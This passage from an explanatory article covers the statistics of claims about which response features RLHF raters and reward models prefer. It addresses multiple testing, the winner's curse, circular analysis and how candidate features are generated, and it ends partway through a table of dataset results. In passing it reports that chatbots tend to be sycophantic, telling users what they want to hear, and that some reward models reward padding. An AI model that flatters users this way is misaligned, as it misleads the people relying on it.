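# Testing which features reward models and human raters prefer when the features were chosen from many candidates

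## What it means to say that a feature is preferred

Developers train chatbots partly on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to push the model towards the kinds of responses people favour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The choices mostly come without reasons, so researchers search them for properties associated with winning, such as bold text, length, a cautious tone or a refusal, and report the strongest associations. How far to believe such a report is a statistical question that depends on what "preferred" means and how researchers measure it.

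### Choices, features and scores

A preference dataset is a list of cases, each with a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was chosen. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which searches such datasets automatically for features, writes a case as $(p, r_A, r_B, y)$, where $y = 1$ if response A is chosen and $y = 0$ if B is chosen. One or more language models usually produce the responses, and a person, the rater, supplies the label, which is a judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

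A feature is a describable property of a response, such as "uses bullet points", that one response in a pair can show more than the other. Researchers score each pair of responses, A and B, as +1 if A shows the feature more, −1 if B does, and 0 if they do not differ. A string search can score "contains a web address". For vaguer features, researchers use an LLM annotator, a language model that reads both responses and marks which one shows the feature. Pairs scored 0 give no information about whether the feature is preferred. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. In votes from the site, Movva and colleagues found that the two responses differed in Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) in 45% of pairs, but in generic one-sentence refusals in only 4%.

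A reward model is a model trained to score responses as human raters would. Developers then use its scores in place of raters, who are too slow to judge every output during training. To build one, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r$, and trains it so that chosen responses get higher numbers than rejected ones. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

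$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measurement. In one example from *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a reward model scored "I don't know" at −7.19 as an answer to a question about France's capital, and scored the correct answer higher. The finding is this difference, because the minus sign means nothing by itself.

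### Two measures of a preference effect

The preference effect of a feature is how much it changes a response's chance of being chosen or, for a reward model, its score. The simplest measure is the win rate, which is how often a response with the feature wins against one without it. A win rate of 50% would mean no preference. A commenter under *Interpreting Preference Models* calculated win rates for two features in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The string "https://" appeared only in the preferred response 199 times and only in the rejected one 940 times, a win rate of 17.5%. For "I don't know" the counts were 165 and 230, a win rate of 42%.

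Many papers instead report a difference in win rate, which is easy to confuse with the win rate itself. Movva and colleagues take the predicted chance that response A wins when A has the feature and subtract the chance that A wins when B has it. If responses with a feature win 53% of the time, A wins 53% of the time when it has the feature and 47% when B has it, so the difference is +6 points. Their largest effect on Chatbot Arena, −31 points for refusing the user's request, corresponds to a win rate of roughly 35%.

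Raw win rates mix features together. Responses with lists tend to be longer, and length has a large effect of its own: on the comparison platform that Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes, a response 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The other usual measure therefore comes from a logistic regression of the choice on the feature with length as a control:

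$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value for the pair (positive when A has more of it), $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\alpha$ accounts for any general preference for A. The coefficient $\beta$ is the preference effect with the length difference held fixed. Movva and colleagues first rescale $z$ and $\ell$ to a standard deviation of 1 so that coefficients can be compared across features.

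One of the paper's coefficients, from a dataset named Community Alignment, is −0.37 for "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list". This means that, for two pairs with the same length difference, one standard deviation more prose in response A multiplies the odds that A wins by $e^{-0.37}$, or 0.69. From even odds, that takes A's chance of winning from 50% to about 41%. (The paper mistakenly has $e^{\beta}$ multiplying the log-odds instead of the odds.) For almost the same feature, the paper also reports a win-rate difference of −48 points, which is mostly the same finding on a different scale. The feature separates the responses in only 16% of pairs, so its standard deviation is small. If one codes it as −1, 0 or +1, the step from "in B" to "in A" spans five standard deviations.

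Controlling for length can greatly change the measured preference for a feature. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, added style features to the regression behind its rankings. With only Markdown features added, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. When length was also included, the coefficient for lists fell to 0.031, and the coefficient for length was 0.249. A report therefore has to state whether it tested "raters prefer lists" or "raters prefer lists among responses of equal length." Both claims rest on correlations, so neither means that lists cause responses to win.

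### Testing one feature named in advance

Suppose a researcher decides, before seeing any labels, to test whether raters prefer bullet points. In 2,000 comparisons, only one of the two responses has bullet points, and raters prefer that response in 1,060 of them, or 53%.

The null hypothesis is that raters have no preference, so that each comparison amounts to a coin toss. Even then the count would rarely come out at exactly 1,000. The standard error gives the typical size of the scatter. For a win rate of 50% over $n$ comparisons it is

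$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{2000}} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. The observed 53% lies 3 points from chance, which is 2.7 standard errors.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least this far from 50% in either direction. For a result 2.7 standard errors from 50%, it is about 0.007, well under the usual threshold of 0.05. It is not the probability that raters are indifferent, which also depends on how plausible a preference for bullet points was beforehand. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 50.8% to 55.2%. If many researchers repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true win rate. The same result expressed as a win-rate difference is +6 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.4. The p-value for a regression coefficient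 is calculated in the same way, from the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error, which the software reports.

The $n$ in the formula counts only comparisons in which the feature differs. If the responses differed in their use of bullet points in just 16% of 2,000 pairs, $n$ would be 320 and the standard error would be 2.8 points, so a 53% win rate could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many of these comparisons.

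The formula also treats the comparisons as independent. Fifty raters who each judged forty pairs would supply less information than 2,000 people who each judged one, because one person's choices resemble each other. The comparisons on Scale AI's platform are closer to independent, since 95.3% of them came from users who made fewer than 20 each.

### Raters and reward models are different objects of study

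Rater choices are noisy. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then justified each choice. They agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's own researchers and raters had agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choices would give 50% agreement. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This is weaker evidence of noise than the agreement figures, because someone can miss a swap without having chosen at random.

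Random errors pull a win rate towards 50%. If one label in five flips at random, a true win rate of 56% shows up as 53.6%. This makes real effects harder to detect without creating false ones, and a larger sample can compensate. Wu argues that much of the error is instead systematic, because the wording and layout of the task influence what people choose. Collecting more labels in the same way would not average out that error.

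A significant result on rater data is also a result about particular kinds of raters judging particular kinds of responses. On Scale AI's platform, 88.6% of users have a college degree and the median age is 31. In Community Alignment, the average rater prefers lists to prose, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters tend to prefer prose. The direction of an effect can also differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters penalize refusals, while HH-RLHF raters penalize responses that comply with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference".

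A reward model, by contrast, usually gives the same text the same score every time, so there is no rater noise to average away. Chance enters through the researcher's sample of prompts and responses. The researcher wants to know whether the model would favour the feature across all prompts and responses of that kind, and the standard error describes how much the answer would shift with another sample. The researcher can use the size of each score gap as well as its direction, by taking the mean gap $\bar d$ over $n$ pairs with standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gaps.

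More data is easy to get here too, since it only requires generating and scoring more text. With 50,000 pairs, the standard error of a win rate drops to 0.22 points, so a win rate of 50.6% is as many standard errors from chance as 53% was with 2,000 pairs. With that much data, even a slight preference can give a small p-value, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance.

All of this concerns one trained reward model, and another may prefer different features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths questions. It paired an incorrect answer with a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The model with the oldest design picked the correct answer far more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models scored the padded version lower, sometimes low enough that a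 concise wrong answer beat it. A claim about reward models in general therefore needs to be tested on a sample of models as well as a sample of texts.

A reward model's preference also doesn't have to match that of its raters. Wu trained reward models on labels with a growing share swapped at random. At 50%, the labels carry no information about what anyone preferred, yet the correlation between score and length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39. It would be wrong to attribute that length effect to human taste.

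### Why the answer matters

Researchers use these findings to correct training data and reward models. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena examples where the refusal feature was strongest. After this change, the score of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. Fein and colleagues instead correct reward models that are already trained. They find the direction in a model's internal representation that corresponds to length or hedging, and remove it before the model computes its score.

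Leaderboard rankings also changed when LMSYS controlled for length and Markdown. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Arena, which now runs the site, still makes such adjustments. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026, votes from a new type of comparison favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry fit.

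If the feature behind such a correction was a fluke, reversing 1,000 labels puts errors into the data. The damage can be hard to see. Wu found that swapping 10% of labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

The calculation that gave 2.7 standard errors and a p-value of 0.007 assumed that the researcher had named bullet points before anyone looked at the choices, but most reported features are named afterward. The commenter who counted "https://" and "I don't know" in HH-RLHF picked those strings because the post they were replying to had singled them out, after a search through 32,000 candidate features in each of six layers of a reward model trained on the same dataset. The web-address effect is about 22 standard errors from chance, which no search of realistic size would produce by luck. The effect for "I don't know" is 3.3 standard errors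 from chance, which would be strong evidence if the string had been chosen in advance. Because it came from a search, the strength of the evidence also depends on how many other strings the search could have turned up, which the standard error formula doesn't take into account.

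## How choosing from many candidates produces false and exaggerated findings

Suppose the researcher who tested bullet points also tests 199 other features, such as bold text, apologies and rhetorical questions, and reports whichever gives the strongest result. The researcher tests each feature with 2,000 comparisons between a response that has it and one that doesn't, so every win rate has the same standard error as before, 1.118 percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the 200 results are independent, as though each feature had its own set of comparisons. Real features overlap. For example, responses with bullet points tend to have bold headings too.

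### What luck alone turns up

Imagine that raters care about none of the 200 features. Each test still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so the researcher should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false positives. The number varies from search to search, and anything from 4 to 16 would be ordinary. A search with no false positives at all is very unlikely:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.95^{200} \approx 0.99996.$$

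A threshold of 0.01 lowers the expected number of false positives to two, but the chance of at least one is still 87%. The bullet-point result had a p-value of 0.007. In about three out of four searches through 200 features that don't matter, at least one feature would have a p-value that low.

How strong does the best of the 200 usually look? Let $p$ be its p-value. The chance that all 200 features give p-values above some level $p$ is $(1-p)^{200}$, and setting this to one half gives the median:

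$$p = 1 - 0.5^{1/200} \approx 0.0035.$$

A p-value of 0.0035 corresponds to 2.9 standard errors, or 3.3 percentage points. So in half of all such searches, the top feature has a win rate above 53.3% or below 46.7%, even though raters are indifferent to it. The 95% confidence interval for a win rate of 53.3% would run from about 51.1% to 55.5%, which excludes 50%. In nine searches out of ten, the top feature's win rate is between 2.7 and 4.1 points away from 50%.

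The same calculation works for any number of features. The table assumes 2,000 comparisons per feature and no real preferences.

| Features searched | Expected p-values below 0.05 | Typical strongest result, in standard errors | Distance from 50%, in points | Its p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.0035 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.00035 |
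| 20,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 0.000035 |

The number of false positives grows in proportion to the search, but the strongest one grows slowly. Going from 200 features to 20,000 only moves it from 2.9 standard errors to 4.1, far short of the 22 for web addresses in HH-RLHF. The effect for "I don't know", at 3.3 standard errors, is about what the best of 650 worthless candidates would show, and the search that led to it covered 192,000. (The comparison is rough, because that search ran over the internals of a reward model and not directly over win rates.)

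When features overlap, the expected number of false positives is still ten, but they occur in clusters. If the 200 features were really 20 features, each described in ten ways, more than a third of searches would find nothing ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), and the others would find ten or more false positives at once. Ten significant results for "uses bullet points", "uses lists", "itemizes its advice" and so on can look like corroboration even though they all reflect the same chance result.

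### Why real effects come out too large

A search also exaggerates the effects of features that raters do care about. If a feature's true win rate is 52%, its measured win rate will usually fall between 50% and 54%, and will average 52% over many repeats of the study. But the researcher reports the feature only when its measured win rate clears some cut-off, which happens mostly when chance has raised it. The reported win rates are therefore too high on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

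A careful researcher with 200 tests would use a strict cut-off. The best known is Bonferroni's, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.00025 here, or 3.66 standard errors. That is 4.1 points, so a feature with a true win rate of 52% has to look like at least 54.1% before anyone hears of it. The average of the estimates that pass comes from the formula for a normal curve with everything below the cut-off removed. Let $\theta$ be the true effect divided by its standard error, $c$ the cut-off and $z$ the estimate, also in standard errors. Then, ignoring the tiny chance of passing in the wrong direction,

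$$E[z \mid z > c] = \theta + \frac{\phi(c - \theta)}{1 - \Phi(c - \theta)},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. The fraction is the exaggeration. For the 2-point effect, $\theta$ = 2/1.118 = 1.79 and $c - \theta$ = 1.87. The denominator, which is the chance of passing, is 0.031, and the numerator is 0.069. Their ratio is 2.26, so the average passing estimate is 4.05 standard errors, or 4.5 points. The feature passes only 3% of the time, and when it does, the researcher reports a win rate of about 54.5% instead of 52%.

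*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) derives the version of this formula that covers both directions and proves that the exaggeration grows as the true effect shrinks relative to its standard error and as the cut-off rises. The table shows both tendencies for 2,000 comparisons.

| True distance from 50%, in points | Chance of p < 0.05 | Average reported if it passes | Chance of passing 3.66 standard errors | Average reported if it passes |
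|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 2.8 | 0.3% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 43% | 3.0 | 3% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 77% | 3.4 | 16% | 4.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 5.0 | 79% | 5.4 |

The strict cut-off removes nearly all the false positives but exaggerates the remaining effects more. It also makes reported sizes almost uninformative for small effects, because true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points are reported as 4.4, 4.5 and 4.7.

The lenient cut-off instead lets through many false findings. Suppose 10 of the 200 features have a true effect of 2 points and the other 190 have none. About 14 features will then reach p < 0.05, and nine or ten of those will be false. The estimated effects will average 3.0 points in size for the real ones and 2.6 for the false ones, so size barely helps to tell them apart.

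Reporting a confidence interval does not correct the exaggeration. When the 2-point feature passes the strict cut-off, its ordinary 95% interval contains the true value only 18% of the time, because the estimate must be above 3.66 standard errors to pass and below 3.75 for the interval to include the true value. Van Zwet and Cator prove more generally that, at the usual 5% threshold, the 95% interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time if the study had less than about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

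Research on exaggerated findings mostly judges studies by their power, which is the chance that a study detects a real effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. At 80% power and the usual significance threshold, the ratio is only 1.12, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Their example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and the others 48%, a difference with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference of less than 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal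 for shrinkage* (2020) reports that clinical trials also have low power, with a median of 13%, at which a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

Exaggeration requires both a significance filter and low power, as Ioannidis (2008) argues in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*. In one of his simulations, the true odds ratio between two groups was 1.10. The median odds ratio among significant results was 1.51 with 250 people per group and 1.23 with 1,000 per group. He adds that errors in the data can worsen the exaggeration by shrinking the measured effect, which lowers power. Preference labels contain many errors. With perfect labels, a feature with a true win rate of 56% would pass the strict cut-off about 96% of the time. If one label in five flips at random, the expected win rate falls to 53.6%, the feature passes a third of the time, and the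 estimates that pass average 54.8%. Label errors lower the estimate and selection raises it, and the two effects can't be separated from the 54.8% alone.

All these calculations start from a true effect, which the researcher doesn't know. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, criticizes Gelman on this point. The 2014 paper recommended such calculations before and after every study, but Gelman has since said that he would not use them in practice and values them mainly as rhetoric. The criticism is fair but limited. The formula shows how badly a study of a given size can mislead, but researchers can't use it to recover a true 52% from a reported 54.5%, because several true effects would produce nearly the same report. Estimating the true size from the same data requires a method that corrects for the selection.

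### Using the same data twice

Neuroscientists argued publicly about this problem in 2009. A functional MRI (fMRI) scan measures blood oxygen in 40,000 to 500,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Many studies correlated activity in these voxels with a personality trait or emotion and found very strong relationships. One study of 13 participants reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued that correlations this high were very unlikely to be right. Questionnaires and scans are both noisy, and they estimated that this noise should keep observed correlations below about 0.74 even if the underlying relationship were perfect.

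"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" reports a survey of how researchers calculated the correlations in 55 articles. Of the 53 articles with responses, 28 had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the trait being studied, then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same scans. A preference researcher does the same thing when they rank 200 features by win rate and report the top five win rates from the same comparisons.

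Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping. An online simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows the mechanism. A simulated brain region responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C and D. The analyst selected the voxels where the response to A most exceeded the response to D, which favoured voxels where noise happened to raise the response to A. In those voxels, the response to A also appeared to exceed the response to B (p < 0.01), although the true difference was zero. The false difference disappeared when the analyst used independent data to select the voxels. According to Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, Kriegeskorte's team found double dipping in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in a year.

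Sorting data into groups can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons that show no overall change after a manipulation. The experimenter splits them by their earlier activity and finds that the quiet ones became more active. Neurons that were quiet partly by chance would become more active even without the manipulation. In preference data, a researcher who uses raters' choices to divide them into those who like lists and those who dislike them, then tests for a difference between the groups on the same choices, is bound to find one.

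Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the published correlations were too high but mainly blamed small samples and strict thresholds rather than double dipping. In his hypothetical study, the researcher avoids Vul's objection by choosing ten brain regions in advance. The true correlation in each region is 0.4, and there are 20 participants. At a significance threshold of 0.005, each region has a 13% chance of reaching significance. An observed correlation must be at least 0.6 to be significant, and the significant ones average 0.69. Two real studies fit this pattern. The first, with 14 participants, found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 for one personality dimension, and a follow-up with 53 participants found −0.28.

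Yarkoni's example shows that writing down the 200 features in advance doesn't prevent exaggeration if the researcher auditing preferences then highlights only the significant ones. Fresh data don't fully prevent it either unless the researcher reports all the new estimates, because omitting those that aren't significant brings back the winner's curse. Vul's diagnosis is still right about the practice it describes, since picking the largest of 100,000 voxels and quoting its effect size from the same scan inflates the result whatever the threshold.

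### Choices that nobody counts

The calculations so far assume a known number of tests. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes how a researcher can have a multiple-testing problem after running a single test, if the data suggested which test to run and different data would have led to a different one.

One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a 2011 study of extrasensory perception by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Participants guessed where on a screen a picture would appear, and for erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. For other pictures they did no better than chance. Gelman and Loken list other results that would have counted as findings: success on all pictures, success on only the non-erotic ones, improvement over the session (learning), decline over the session (fatigue), or a difference between men and women. Bem and his colleagues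 replied that they had predicted the erotic-picture result from earlier experiments and had not explored the data. Gelman and Loken accept this account of the researchers' motives but don't think it answers their criticism. The theory was so loose that even guessing significantly worse than chance on erotic pictures would have fitted it, so many different statistical hypotheses corresponded to the same scientific one.

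A researcher studying chatbot preferences has as much freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. Suppose responses with bulleted lists win 50.4% of the time overall. The researcher reasons that lists suit how-to questions, checks those, and finds that lists win 54% of the time. This check is reasonable and adds only one test, but the researcher could have explained a win on coding questions or a loss on emotional ones just as easily. With five kinds of prompt, three definitions of a list, and the option to control for length, there are 30 possible analyses of this feature and 6,000 across all 200 features. Many overlap, so the effective number is smaller, but still well above 200.

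These choices can change an estimate substantially. Ioannidis measures their influence by the vibration ratio, which is the largest effect that defensible analyses of one dataset can produce, divided by the smallest. He simulated a study of 250 people with an odds ratio of 2.10. By adjusting for irrelevant variables, excluding up to 10% of participants and recoding 2% of the data, he could get odds ratios from 1.48 to 2.88, a vibration ratio of 1.95. In LMSYS's regressions, a single choice produced a larger spread, because the coefficient for lists was more than three times as large without a control for length. Such a spread becomes a problem when researchers see the results before deciding which one to report.

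Some researchers respond that a paper should report what they found, even if other data would have led them to a different analysis. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but reply that the p-value then loses its meaning, because it gives the chance of a result this extreme only when the analysis is fixed. The pattern may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than a p-value of 0.01 implies.

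### When selection hardly matters

Gelman and Loken also say that multiplicity is a minor worry when real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. Preference datasets can meet the first two conditions. With 100,000 comparisons per feature, the standard error of a win rate is 0.158 points, and the strongest of 200 features that don't matter typically lies 2.9 × 0.158 = 0.46 points from chance. A feature that wins 65% of the time is 15 points from chance, or about 95 standard errors. No plausible number of candidates or unplanned choices would produce that by luck, and selection adds almost nothing to its size. Even the 2-point effect that was a problem with 2,000 comparisons now always passes the strict cut-off, and its average reported size is 2 points, which is correct. With this much data, the winner's curse affects only features within a point or so of 50%.

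A dataset of the same size can hold very few comparisons for a rare feature. If each of 200 features differs between the two responses in only one pair per thousand, 100,000 pairs supply 100 comparisons per feature. The standard error is then 5 points, and if none of the features matters, the largest measured effect is typically 14.6 points. The 15-point effect that was beyond doubt in the earlier example is now about what chance would produce. A real 2-point effect reaches p < 0.05 only 7% of the time. In those cases, the estimate averages nearly 12 points in size, and about one in eight has the wrong sign.

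Rare features also displace common ones from the top of a list ranked by raw win rate. Suppose none of the 200 features matter, and half appear in 100 comparisons each while the other half appear in 100,000. The strongest rare feature will typically be about 13.5 points from chance and the strongest common one 0.4 points, so the top of the list will consist almost entirely of rare features. Refusals on Chatbot Arena are not as rare as that. They separate the responses in 4% of pairs, which in a dataset of 100,000 would leave 4,000 comparisons and a standard error of 0.8 points. Movva and colleagues found an effect of about 15 points for refusals, which would be far larger than that standard error.

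Correlated ratings have a similar effect, but it can't be seen from the number of rows. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of a leading journal and found that 12% of its papers treated related observations as independent and another 36% were suspected of doing so. Suppose 500 people each judge 200 comparisons, the average person is indifferent to every feature, and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. The 100,000 comparisons then carry about as much information as 9,100 independent ones, and the standard error of each win rate is 3.3 times what the usual formula gives. A researcher using that formula would find about 110 of the 200 features significant at 0.05, and more than 50 would pass even the strict cut-off.

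## Where candidate features come from and how to count them

The false-positive calculations for the 200 features assumed that the number of candidates was known. Correcting for a search requires knowing how many candidates it covered, but published analyses rarely include that number. The candidate pool includes every feature that the researcher examined, or could have examined, before choosing what to report.

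A discarded feature counts if the raters' choices (or a reward model's scores) could have influenced the decision to drop it. Other discarded features can be left out of the count. Suppose a researcher starts with 250 features and drops 50 before seeing any choices, because an LLM annotator marks them inconsistently. If raters are indifferent, their choices are random and unrelated to which features survived, so the count is 200. If the researcher instead drops 50 features because their win rates are close to 50%, the remaining 200 include every feature whose win rate was far from 50% by chance, so the count is still 250.

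### Lists that researchers write by hand

The simplest source of candidates is a list drawn up in advance. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of why chatbots tell users what they want to hear. They had a language model mark 23 features, such as whether a response matches the user's beliefs, and fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to raters' choices. A Bayesian regression includes a prior expectation about how large the coefficients are likely to be, which can pull weakly supported ones towards zero and so reduce the winner's curse. They also checked how well the fitted model predicted choices in held-out pairs. Good accuracy on these pairs shows that the 23 features together help predict raters' choices, but it doesn't show that each coefficient is right, because a few strong features can account for most of the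 accuracy.

A list of 23 features may leave out others that its writers considered and dropped, so there may have been more than 23 candidates. Writers also borrow features from earlier work. Researchers have searched HH-RLHF for years, so a new list may include length or hedging because someone already found them in that data. Testing them there again adds little independent evidence, even if the new researcher never looked at a label before writing the list.

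The number of features can also be much smaller than the number of results. In the study that trained reward models on partly swapped labels, Wu measured 13 surface properties of 17,104 responses, including word count, question marks, list items and the share of capital letters. He correlated each with the reward score using both Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which uses only their rank order. With seven training conditions (five rates of random swapping and two of targeted swapping), this gives 13 × 2 × 7 = 182 correlations, or 364 if he analysed his two model designs separately. A chart shows six "key" features. Wu applied Bonferroni corrections to other tests in the paper but reported no tests of these correlations.

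The number of candidates hardly matters for length, because the clean model's correlation between length and score was 0.16. With 17,104 responses, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.008, so the largest of 182 correlations between unrelated quantities would typically be about 0.02.

The choice of coefficient matters more. Wu reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 as the share of swapped labels grew from none to half, but the first figure is a Pearson coefficient and the second is a Spearman coefficient. Pearson's coefficient rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swapping, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. Wu attributes the drop to scores being squeezed towards zero, but shrinking every score by the same factor leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged, so this can't be the whole explanation. Spearman's coefficient, which compares rank order, may still better describe a model trained on noise. But a reader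 who sees only "0.16 to 0.39" can't tell that using Pearson's coefficient throughout, also a reasonable choice, would have shown no overall increase.

### Lists that a language model proposes

A language model can write the list instead. Inverse Constitutional AI, published by Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues in 2025, is meant to compress a preference dataset into a short list of principles that explain it. According to Movva and colleagues, a language model reads individual preference pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The method then groups similar proposals, has a language model annotate the data with the candidates, and ranks them using the annotations. It returns five principles by default. If the model proposes three principles for each of 500 pairs, it writes 1,500 candidates, and a paper that prints only the best five leaves out almost all of them.

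Even 1,500 may be too low, because the model is shown which response won before it proposes principles. It can leave out any number of properties that don't fit the choice, and these can't be counted. Grouping similar proposals is harmless if it uses only their wording.

Showing the model the winners also gives a feature a head start if the researcher later tests it on the same pairs. Suppose that raters don't care about a feature, and that the model proposes it because it appeared in the winning response in five of the pairs it read. If 2,000 pairs differ in this feature, five guaranteed wins move its expected win rate only from 50% to 50.1%. If only 40 pairs differ in it, the expected win rate is

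$$\frac{5 + 0.5 \times 35}{40} = 56\%.$$

For rare features, then, leaving out the pairs in the prompt can matter as much as counting the proposals.

VibeCheck (Dunlap et al., 2024) looks for traits that distinguish two chatbots, such as friendliness or humour. A language model reads pairs of their answers and proposes traits, and a panel of language models then marks which answer shows each trait more. The method drops traits on which the panel disagrees, then repeats the search on answers that the remaining traits don't distinguish. Finally, it measures how well the final set of traits predicts which chatbot wrote an answer and which answer users preferred.

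Dropping traits because the panel disagrees doesn't use the voters' choices, so those traits don't count as tests of preference. Searching for differences between chatbots can also turn up traits that win without influencing votes. Suppose one chatbot wins 55% of its comparisons with another because its answers are more accurate. If its answers also show more of some trait in 90% of pairs, and the other chatbot's show more in the rest, the answer with more of that trait will win 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 45% = 54% of the time, even if no voter cares about the trait. A search that collects ten such traits will seem to have found ten preferences, although they all reflect one difference in accuracy.

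Some searches run in rounds, each generating new candidates from the highest-scoring ones in the round before. The number of features in the last round is a poor guide to how many the search tried.

### Lists learned from the responses

*What's In My Human Feedback?* takes its candidate features from the responses and does not use the raters' choices in the first two steps. Movva and colleagues begin with an embedding model, which converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They subtract response B's numbers from response A's. The result describes how the two responses differ, but in a form no human can read.

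To make it readable, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that re-expresses a dense list of numbers as a few active entries from a learned list. For each pair, the SAE computes 32 values, sets most of them to zero, and tries to rebuild the original difference from the rest:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B, \qquad z = \mathrm{sparse}(W_{\text{in}}\, e_\Delta), \qquad \hat e_\Delta = W_{\text{out}}\, z.$$

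Training adjusts the two matrices to make $\hat e_\Delta$ as close as possible to $e_\Delta$. In each batch, the SAE keeps only the largest values, leaving an average of four nonzero values per pair. Because about four values must represent the 1,536 numbers in $e_\Delta$, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs. The training objective also requires the first eight features to reconstruct $e_\Delta$ reasonably well by themselves, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features. Most SAEs allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues found that these learned every feature twice, once for each response, so their SAE also allows negative values.

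The second step describes each feature in words. A language model reads five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values and writes a short description of how the responses differ. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the SAE's values. Movva and colleagues discard features whose fidelity is not statistically significant.

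Only the third step uses the raters' choices. It fits the logistic regression with a length control separately for each remaining feature. The table shows the largest differences in win rate in each direction for seven datasets.

| Dataset | Features kept, of 32 | Predict choices after correction | Largest positive effect, in points | Largest negative effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 22 | 7 | Markdown formatting, +19 | refuses the request, −31 |
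| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | direct, practical suggestions, +36 | prose instead of lists, −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | neutral tone without profanity, +14 | deflects instead of answering, −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | informative answer of several sentences, +44 | answers only "yes", −32 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | concise, direct advice, +31 | brief reply without substance, −12 |
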